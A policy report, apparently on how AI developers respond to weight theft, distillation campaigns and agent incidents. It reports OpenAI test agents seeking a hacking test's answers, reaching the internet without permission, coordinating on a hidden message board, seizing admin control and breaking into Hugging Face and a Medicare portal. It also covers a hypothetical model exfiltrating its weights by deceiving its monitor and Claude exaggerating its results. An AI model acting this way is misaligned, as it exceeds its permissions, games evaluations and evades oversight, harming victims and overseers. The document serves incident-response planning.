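The developer does not have to file an incident report with California or New York, because nobody has died or been injured. It probably does not have to report the theft under ordinary data breach laws either. Legal 500 explains that these laws generally apply when somebody acquires personal information such as Social Security numbers or bank details, and model weights are not that kind of information. If the hacker also took customer records, the breach laws would apply to those records.

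No single federal framework covers AI security incidents. Legal 500 lists several federal bodies that might be involved, including the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, each with its own threshold. A publicly traded company would have to decide quickly whether the theft was important enough to investors to require disclosure. The Vanguard USA reported in October that a Senate bill would, if enacted, require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

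The EU code calls for a report by 16 January. The developer may therefore have to describe the theft of an American model to EU officials, even though no AI-specific law requires it to tell the US federal government. The developer would be wise to call the FBI first, if only because investigators may have views on what the EU report should contain.

Two other provisions of the state laws apply even when there is no injury. Large developers must publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. If this company promises in its framework to notify the government of any confirmed theft within 48 hours, it could face a penalty for failing to do so. The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. From 11 January, a press officer who repeated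 last year's statement that the company's weights are secure could breach that prohibition.

The answers change if the investigation finds that the model copied its own weights by deceiving the monitoring system. If this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, it could be the fourth kind of critical safety incident, which does not require an injury. The developer would then have 72 hours to report to New York and 15 days to report to California. The October practices would also apply in full. On the first day, the company may know only that a large file has left its systems, so it should prepare both sets of reports.

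The developer's duties also change if somebody is hurt later. Suppose investigators tell the developer on 8 February that a patient died after criminals used the stolen model to disable a hospital's computers. New York's deadline would fall 72 hours later, on 11 February, and California's on 23 February. If the criminals were threatening more hospitals, the developer would have to inform an appropriate authority by 9 February.

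A developer might never learn that criminals used a stolen copy of its model against a hospital. It can't see what the thief does with the copy, and the hospital may not know which model the criminals used. Legal 500 notes that proving a link between a compromised model and a particular harm takes expert testimony. New York requires only a reasonable belief, but even that needs some evidence, which the developer is badly placed to collect.

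Legal 500 recommends preparing decision trees for these questions and holding exercises with facts that do not fit existing laws. A theft without known harm would make a good exercise. Staff who practice only with cases that clearly require a report would not learn what to do when the law does not cover an incident.

### What a duty to report settles

Reporting duties may not help much when the government's response is undefined, because no recipient has to act on the report. California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report and may, but need not, pass it on. New York's office has the same duty and discretion. Neither law requires the recipient to investigate, answer the developer, inform the FBI or warn other companies, so a developer may know no more about the government's plans after filing than it did before.

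The timing of required reports is also hard to reconcile with the laws' purpose. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives the usual case for reporting, that governments need to hear of incidents to intervene before they become catastrophic. For stolen weights, the best time to intervene is before the thief has used them, but the state laws require no incident report at that stage. California's first yearly review of its definitions is due by 1 January 2027, but it covers only which models and companies the law regulates, not what counts as an incident.

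Defenders of reporting duties can reply that the developer at least knows where to send the report, when it is due and roughly what to put in it. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Staff can draft such a report today and leave blanks for the facts. The NRC's format guides similarly let a licensee complete its own part without seeing the federal plan. A legal deadline also cuts short the argument inside a company between engineers who want to call for help and lawyers who worry about an investigation.

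This reply is convincing for incidents that the laws cover. It is much weaker for a theft without known harm, for which the state laws set no deadline and perhaps offer no protected way to report. The exemptions from public records laws protect reports of critical safety incidents. A company that voluntarily told California about a theft that did not qualify as one could not be sure of the same protection, and should ask its lawyers before sending technical details.

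The EU code gives developers a channel and a deadline for reporting such a theft, but the AI Office has no power to investigate a crime in the United States. An American developer therefore has to set its own deadline for calling the FBI and CISA. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would be too long, because the chance to freeze a stolen copy on a rented server may be gone by the end of the first day.

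## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation campaigns

A distillation campaign can last months, so a developer has more time to respond to one than to a theft of weights. Three federal agencies say Chinese companies have run such campaigns since at least late 2024. American developers began responding before the government had said what it would do. OpenAI and Anthropic made their accusations in February 2026, the White House published its intentions in April, and the agencies issued advice for developers in September.

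### What a distiller gets

A distiller has a model's answers but not its weights, so it needs a model of its own to train on them. Developers build a model's basic capabilities in pretraining, which takes enormous computing power, and then refine how it performs particular tasks in post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that answers from other companies' models help mainly with post-training.

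Distillation does not always need much data. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with a second OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because developers could reuse the result of one expensive query.

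Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, conceded in April that distillers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The same article describes foreign entities as "cracking into" American networks. That description is misleading because a distiller sends questions through the same interfaces as other customers.

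A distilled model also probably lacks the original's safeguards, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. The distiller collects answers about code and reasoning, so the training data will contain few refusals.

One advantage distillers have over a thief is that they can switch to each new model as it comes out, whereas stolen weights are a copy of a single model. Anthropic released a new version of its Claude model during a campaign that it attributed to the Chinese company MiniMax. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

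### Why the queries look normal

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Chinese developers get around this through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

A single request in a distillation campaign can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A real analyst might write the same prompt. The campaign becomes visible only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

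The traffic from each account can be modest too. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. With almost 25,000 accounts, that averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could reach in a morning. Usage probably varied across accounts, but a limit strict enough to stop the average account would also have blocked many paying customers.

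A model's step-by-step reasoning makes especially good training material, but developers often hide it. Anthropic observed accounts it linked to DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Detection software can look for such distinctive requests, although a teacher might make one too.

### What developers did on their own

According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI wrote to members of the House select committee on China in February 2026 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distill models from OpenAI and other US companies. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

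| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
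| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data, network infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

Anthropic made these attributions itself rather than waiting for the government. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic expressed high confidence in the attributions, but outsiders could not check them because it published a summary rather than the underlying records.

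Anthropic also controlled its own countermeasures. It built software to recognize distillation patterns and coordinated accounts. It tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which distillers had exploited most. It began developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Banning accounts had limited effect because the proxy networks replaced each one.

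The MiniMax campaign involved a harder choice about when to ban accounts. Anthropic detected it before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could watch the traffic move to the new version of Claude. Banning every suspicious account at once stops the copying but shows the distiller which accounts the company has found. If the company leaves some open, it learns more about the campaign but gives away more answers. Anthropic did not explain how it made this decision. A response plan should assign it to a named person.

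Stricter checks can also drive away honest customers. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that leading companies have had mixed success in detecting and preventing misuse, and that they have to balance prevention against easy access to their products (Toner, 2026).

### Sharing information between competitors

A company that uncovers a proxy network has information its competitors need, because these networks resell several companies' models. Anthropic said in February that it was giving technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers have coordinated somewhat against distillation. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April Bloomberg report that this sharing remained limited because companies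 were unsure what antitrust law allowed them to exchange.

Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and an agreement between two of them on which customers to cut off could look like a boycott. The Just Security article argues that courts would probably allow narrow exchanges of security data, such as the signatures of fraudulent accounts. They would apply the "rule of reason", which weighs a practice's benefits against its harm to competition. But lawyers would have to examine each case, and a cautious lawyer could delay a warning until the distillers had moved to new accounts.

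The government has solved a similar problem before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress wrote that position into law in 2015. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked both agencies for similar guidance on distillation.

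Developers can't issue that guidance themselves, but they can have their lawyers approve in advance a list of the kinds of data staff may share. Staff can then send a competitor the addresses of a proxy network on the day they find it.

### The April memo and the Model Theft Act

Kratsios sent his memo, known as NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 23 April. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the measures the first major US response to the companies' complaints. Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. He did not name any companies, although OpenAI and Anthropic had named some two months earlier.

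The administration committed to telling US developers about large-scale distillation attempts, including the tactics and actors involved. It also said it would help the companies coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

This made the government's role public but left it unsettled. A developer could now expect some intelligence and, eventually, some advice. But the commitments that Just Security quotes have no deadlines and do not identify an office to call, and the government promised to explore measures without committing to take any.

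On 24 April the State Department reportedly instructed its diplomats to warn foreign governments about extraction by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander".

Congress was considering a more definite scheme, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which was introduced on 15 April according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. The executive branch would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the suppliers of fraudulent accounts. It would also publish a list of attackers, report to Congress and update the report every year for three years. Developers could volunteer information through a confidential channel. Officials would vote on whether to add attackers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts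 exports to named foreign organizations, and the President could freeze the attackers' assets.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. The bill then had to pass the full House and the Senate, possibly as part of the annual defense authorization bill, and be signed by the President. If it is not law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

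The bill would allow but not require the President to impose asset freezes. The Just Security article treats this discretion as a strength, because a penalty that the President can postpone or withdraw gives Chinese companies a reason to stop. The discretion is less useful to a developer writing a plan, since the government may withhold the penalty for reasons unrelated to the developer's case.

### Threats of sanctions

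In a related case, the administration had by mid-June held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, although an interagency panel had approved the additions. It did so to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The panel may have had reasons other than distillation, but the delay shows that trade diplomacy can override a decision officials have already prepared.

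The April memo did not noticeably deter distillers either. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba began the day before the memo and continued for six weeks after it. Anthropic reported it to senators and White House officials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The company also asked the government for help, but Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune that existing export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale.

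In July, Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to a US official quoted by The Straits Times, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting if distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to such theft.

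### The September advisory

The NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory on 8 September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models each had targeted. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies accused Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies linked Moonshot to 18 American models.

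The agencies also said that the companies sent some requests through cloud providers and resellers that strip out identifying data, and others through a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations". When a developer blocked one route, the distillers' software switched to another automatically. A developer that sees only its own traffic would have trouble following a campaign across all these platforms.

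The agencies judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop reports that, by the agencies' account, leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. Anthropic had traced traffic to individual researchers using its own records, but it had no comparable way to find out what Chinese officials knew.

Liu Chang, speaking for the Chinese embassy, rejected the accusations and called them an intentional attack on China's progress in AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

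The advisory recommends three immediate steps for developers (Edwards, 2026, *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*). The first is to monitor for unusual accounts, including those whose usage is out of proportion to their subscriptions. The second is to share intelligence with other developers, cloud platforms and resellers. The third is to subtly alter answers to suspected distillers so that they are less valuable for training. Anthropic had announced work on all three in February, so the agencies were largely endorsing what at least one company was already doing.

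Altering answers could harm innocent customers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. The agencies recommended informing legitimate researchers, but a developer can only do that if it knows who they are. A company that alters answers needs a threshold for suspicion and a person who approves each use. It should also prefer changes that leave the answer correct, such as omitting intermediate reasoning, because a subtly wrong answer about a drug dose could injure someone.

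The table measures the government's response from Anthropic's disclosure on 23 February.

| Government action | Date in 2026 | Days after the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo | 23 April | 59 |
| Formal message to Beijing | 24 April | 60 |
| Talks in Chengdu | July | 128 to 158 |
| Advisory with names and advice | 8 September | 197 |
| Sanctions over distillation | Commerce still citing earlier warnings on 17 November | More than 267 |

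These delays would be far more damaging after a theft of weights, when closing accounts and changing answers would no longer help.

### Whether distillation is theft

Anthropic complained in February that the three companies had broken its terms of service and its regional restrictions. OpenAI's terms also restrict using its models' answers to develop competing models. Breaking a contract is not the same as stealing, and The Straits Times states that distillation is not illegal. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the federal agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to its use on an industrial scale to extract restricted capabilities.

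The case against the six companies is strongest on their alleged methods. Opening thousands of fraudulent accounts and disguising where requests come from are deceptive, whatever the customer does with the answers. It is less clear that training on the answers is wrong in itself.

American developers are also in an awkward position to complain about distillation because, as CyberScoop points out, artists, authors and media organizations are suing them for training models on copyrighted work. A developer could coherently argue that training on published text is lawful but lying to get an account is not, though this would be an objection to the false accounts rather than to distillation itself.

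How the conduct is classified partly determines who can respond. If it is theft of intellectual property, Bessent's threat of sanctions applies, and Chinese officials have said they are open to acting. If it is only a breach of contract, the developer would have to take legal action against a company in China. Chinese developers also seem unsure of the boundary. They have asked Beijing's industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organized collection of answers for training, according to one person familiar with the discussions.

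### How much distillation narrows the gap

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot said its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to the model's architecture, not distillation, according to VOA.

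Most of those who have taken a position have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports controls on chip exports to China and has argued that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. The federal agencies described distillation as "the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. They also said that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it obtained through distillation. If so, the model cost more than that, but this does not show how much of its ability came from American models' answers.

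Outsiders have trouble measuring how much a distiller gains. The gain probably depends on the skill the distiller targets, the design of its model and how well it uses the data, according to an earlier Just Security article. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide, since the Shanghai researchers worked with about 5,000 answers while Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax.

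A better test is what happens when developers block distillation. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but had not done so by 26 November. An anonymous person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). A US rule restricting Chinese companies' access to computing power in overseas data centers took effect only on 19 November, so it probably does not explain most of the delay up to 26 November. The same person said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, which will make the two causes difficult to separate.

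Chan expects measures against distillation to affect the smaller releases between flagships in the nearer term, and limits on computing power to have a major effect on the flagships. Z.AI's releases in November do not fully fit that pattern. Its flagship was late, but on 23 November it released GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing model. Z.AI says a new design lets the update match models about three to four times its size. If this is true, it supports the view that engineering matters as well as distillation, though one company's releases in a single month are weak evidence.

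## Misuse and unauthorized agent actions: who was told, and when

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group of spies had used its Claude model to attack other organizations. In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack either. None of the three incidents was a theft of a developer's weights, but both developers had to decide, as they would after a theft, what to shut off, which victims to warn and whether to call a government. OpenAI took about a month to tell the Australians, but says it told Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to that break-in.

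### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

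As in a distillation campaign, each request looked legitimate on its own, and only the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic did not say when the activity began, so outsiders can't work out how long it went unnoticed.

Anthropic then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them, at the risk of alerting the group. During those ten days, it also notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It did not name the authorities or date the notices. It also did not explain when a notice would be inappropriate, so an organization that the group targeted unsuccessfully may have received no warning.

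Anthropic disclosed the campaign to the public on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. Its full report is hard to check from outside. Anthropic named no victims and included no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other companies could look for in their own logs. It estimated Claude's share of the work from its own records, which cover only the use of Claude. Anthropic did volunteer that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords or other credentials that did not work, which makes the campaign look less impressive.

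The missing indicators matter more to a defender than the exact percentage. Anthropic may have shared them privately, since it notified industry partners as well as the authorities. Organizations it did not notify had to wait two months for a description of the threat, and even then had nothing specific to search for.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. They were taking an internal test of hacking ability and were looking for the answers. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes several earlier signs of trouble.

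In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating with others through an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same kind of activity in the hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. This time OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and withdrew the agents' credentials, but the tests resumed on 7 July.

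The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand why the message board mattered, although another team had seen agents using one in May. The company had much of the information it needed, but the people with the authority to stop the tests had not connected it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice several warnings and to act on them.

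### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and reported it to law enforcement. It knew that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model it was or whose.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity on the company's network, which they did not yet connect with Hugging Face. While investigating on 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we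 have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* summarizes a Reuters report that gives a different account of those days. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realized on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's post, that its agent was responsible. Four people, including a Hugging Face co-founder, said that the companies first communicated on 20 July. OpenAI replied that the reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. A routine customer inquiry on 17 July might never have reached the co-founder, which would explain the discrepancy over first contact. The discrepancy over when OpenAI knew is more serious, because if it knew on 16 July, it waited four days to tell Hugging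 Face.

It is also unclear when OpenAI told the US government. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack, according to Fox Business. The FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had also reported the matter. On 23 July Rozen reported for Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the President's technology adviser, had received a briefing, but Rozen did not say who gave it. In its technical report's section on the initial response, OpenAI mentions contacts with outside experts, a software supplier and Hugging Face, but not with any government agency.

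OpenAI took longer to shut everything off than to make the connection. It began stopping the hacking tests soon after it investigated the alert. By 23 July it had shut down the reported work involving that family of internal models and locked down the weights, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the model most responsible. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which it had initially missed. In a 28 July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was still notifying service owners.

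### What the August reports covered

OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI systems, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behavior.

OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. It already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software's ability to recognize this kind of behavior after learning what the agents did.

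The outside investigators could not check OpenAI's account of detection and notification, because the period they were given ended on 13 July, six days before the alert that started OpenAI's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, also says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI defined this period. Redwood Research's version (2026) gives an earlier start date, 26 June, but the same end date.

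The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A narrow scope made sense for such a short visit, but it left out the period for which Reuters and OpenAI give different accounts of who knew what. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate key findings, but it did so as an expert assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

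### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident happened before the Hugging Face breach but came to light after it. On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, denied it access to some information. The agent got around the restriction and read non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records.

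OpenAI found the intrusion during a review of past agent activity it began after the Hugging Face breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. On 1 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Marles in person. Critics have faulted OpenAI for not raising the intrusion at that meeting, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. OpenAI's security team sent its first notice nine days after the meeting, in an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

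Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, admitted to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company's response had not been good enough and that it should have informed the affected parties much earlier. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon also described new measures to prevent a repeat. When asked whether staff had used AI to write the email, he said he did not think so but would check. The Guardian then reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the email, though people had reviewed and sent it.

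The most detailed evidence since the hearing concerns the government's side. On 23 November, at a senator's request, the minister for government services released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. Australian Eastern Standard Time on Thursday 10 September, in an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day and did not see the email until 2:12 p.m. on Friday. They began to verify the flaw on Monday.

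Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, according to TechRadar. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, Australian time.

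### The intervals compared

The table shows the time from the start of each incident until the company first detected relevant activity, and from then until the first known notice.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to victim | Detection to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, detected by Anthropic | Unknown | Within about 10 days for the victims it notified | Within about 10 days |
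| Hugging Face breach, detected by OpenAI | 8 days | 1 day | Unknown, but the White House knew within 4 days |
| Hugging Face breach, detected by Hugging Face | About 2 to 4 days | Not applicable, since it was the victim | Within about 3 days |
| Medicare portal, detected by OpenAI | 54 days | 29 days | 29 days, since the victim was a government agency |

The figure of eight days makes OpenAI look better than it should. The alert on 19 July was about the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, and by then Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its systems and told the public. If Reuters' sources are right that OpenAI recognized its role on 16 July, it took four days to notify Hugging Face.

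OpenAI's notice came 83 days after the Medicare breach, not 84 as TechRadar reports. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so counting from 18 June to the Australian date of the email adds a day.

### Where the delays came from

Poor detection caused the longest delay. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the Medicare intrusion for almost eight weeks. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed it. OpenAI found it only by reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs, which it might have had no reason to do if the agents had not attacked Hugging Face.

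But OpenAI's choices explain some of its poor detection. It had monitoring software but did not use it on the hacking tests. On 27 June its staff detected the agents' activity and decided to let the test continue, so better detection would not have helped much on that occasion.

The 29 days of silence after the Medicare discovery were also mostly OpenAI's choice. OpenAI could justify delaying a full report, but not a first warning, on the grounds that it needed time to establish what the agent had read and that a mistaken or incomplete notice might have caused unnecessary alarm. The eventual email had only five paragraphs, and OpenAI offered to supply the supporting evidence later. It had told Hugging Face about its role in July, when its investigation was far from complete.

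One difference is that Hugging Face had already gone public, while OpenAI may have been the only organization that knew about the Medicare breach. OpenAI therefore felt less pressure to disclose the breach. On 26 August, it published its technical report, which included a plan to clarify who decides whether to notify affected parties. By then it had known about the Medicare breach for two weeks and had not notified Services Australia.

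The lack of a suitable channel caused a shorter delay than OpenAI's silence did, but the delay was still more than a week. OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent its message to an address that Services Australia had set up for reports of security flaws. Staff there handled it much like any other tip about a flaw. They needed a separate route for a company reporting that its own system had broken in, and OpenAI could have used one by phoning the Australian Signals Directorate. The government also had no quick way to pass the news upward, which was not OpenAI's fault.

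Hugging Face had a different problem in deciding whom to tell. It had evidence of an attack by an unknown AI model, and the companies that might have recognized that evidence were its customers and competitors. OpenAI got in touch after reading Hugging Face's public post. OpenAI's server name had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, so a private alert to the main developers a few days before the post, with the addresses and accounts the attacker had used, might have led OpenAI to its own agents sooner.

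If a legal deadline like New York's, which is 72 hours from discovery, had covered the Medicare breach, it could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54.

### Misuse compared with an agent's own acts

People directed the GTG-1002 campaign, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal without being told to. Those two incidents would therefore be SI control incidents under the October guidance. Whether people directed an attack affects what a company can shut off and whether it has a good reason to keep the attack quiet.

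A company dealing with misuse faces human opponents, who may open new accounts after a ban and will read any announcement. Investigators may want time to watch them or trace their other victims. Anthropic's two-month wait before publication is therefore easier to defend, especially since it had contacted affected organizations and the authorities well before then.

When a company's own agent does the damage, the company can end the run, and warning the victim is unlikely to tip off an attacker. Any remaining reasons for silence tend to be about protecting the company, such as from lawsuits or bad publicity. The victim also depends on the company for much of the evidence. Services Australia could inspect its own server, but only OpenAI had the record of the agent's instructions and reasoning.

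A theft of weights by an outside hacker combines the harder parts of misuse and unauthorized agent actions. The hacker may react to publicity, and the developer may be the only organization that knows about the theft. The response plan should therefore set separate deadlines for private warnings and a public announcement. The announcement can wait if investigators have a reason to delay it, but the developer should warn the FBI privately while it is still working out what happened.

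OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts is also useful against theft. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A developer could apply the same rule to very large outgoing transfers, so that staff could cut one off without proof of theft. Somebody also has to compare alerts across teams, because the warnings of May, June and July looked less serious separately than they would have together.

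The saved version that OpenAI missed until 29 July suggests that a developer should work out where all the copies of its model are before any theft. Otherwise, it can't quickly tell which of them a thief could have reached.

The Medicare email shows why a plan needs a named official and a phone number for each government the company may have to warn, and why it should count a notice as delivered only when someone confirms receiving it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its initial responses "fell short". A phone call on the day OpenAI discovered the breach would have avoided most of the criticism over notification, even though the company had taken 54 days to find it.

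Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Z.AI model that they could run on their own machines, and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check such a model in advance. An AI developer has its own models, but it might have to take them offline after a theft, so its investigators would need a model that they could still trust and use.

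## What developers and RAND have published about stolen model weights

Most published work on stolen weights is about preventing theft. RAND has written detailed security standards, and developers have promised stronger protection as their models become more capable. The public documents give much less detail about what a company would do when it discovered that somebody had copied its weights.

### The record of weight theft

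The second International AI Safety Report found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The distillation campaigns and agent break-ins of 2026 did not involve weight theft, because the distillers collected models' answers and the agents attacked other organizations. Outsiders have therefore never been able to study how a developer responds to weight theft, although they did study OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach.

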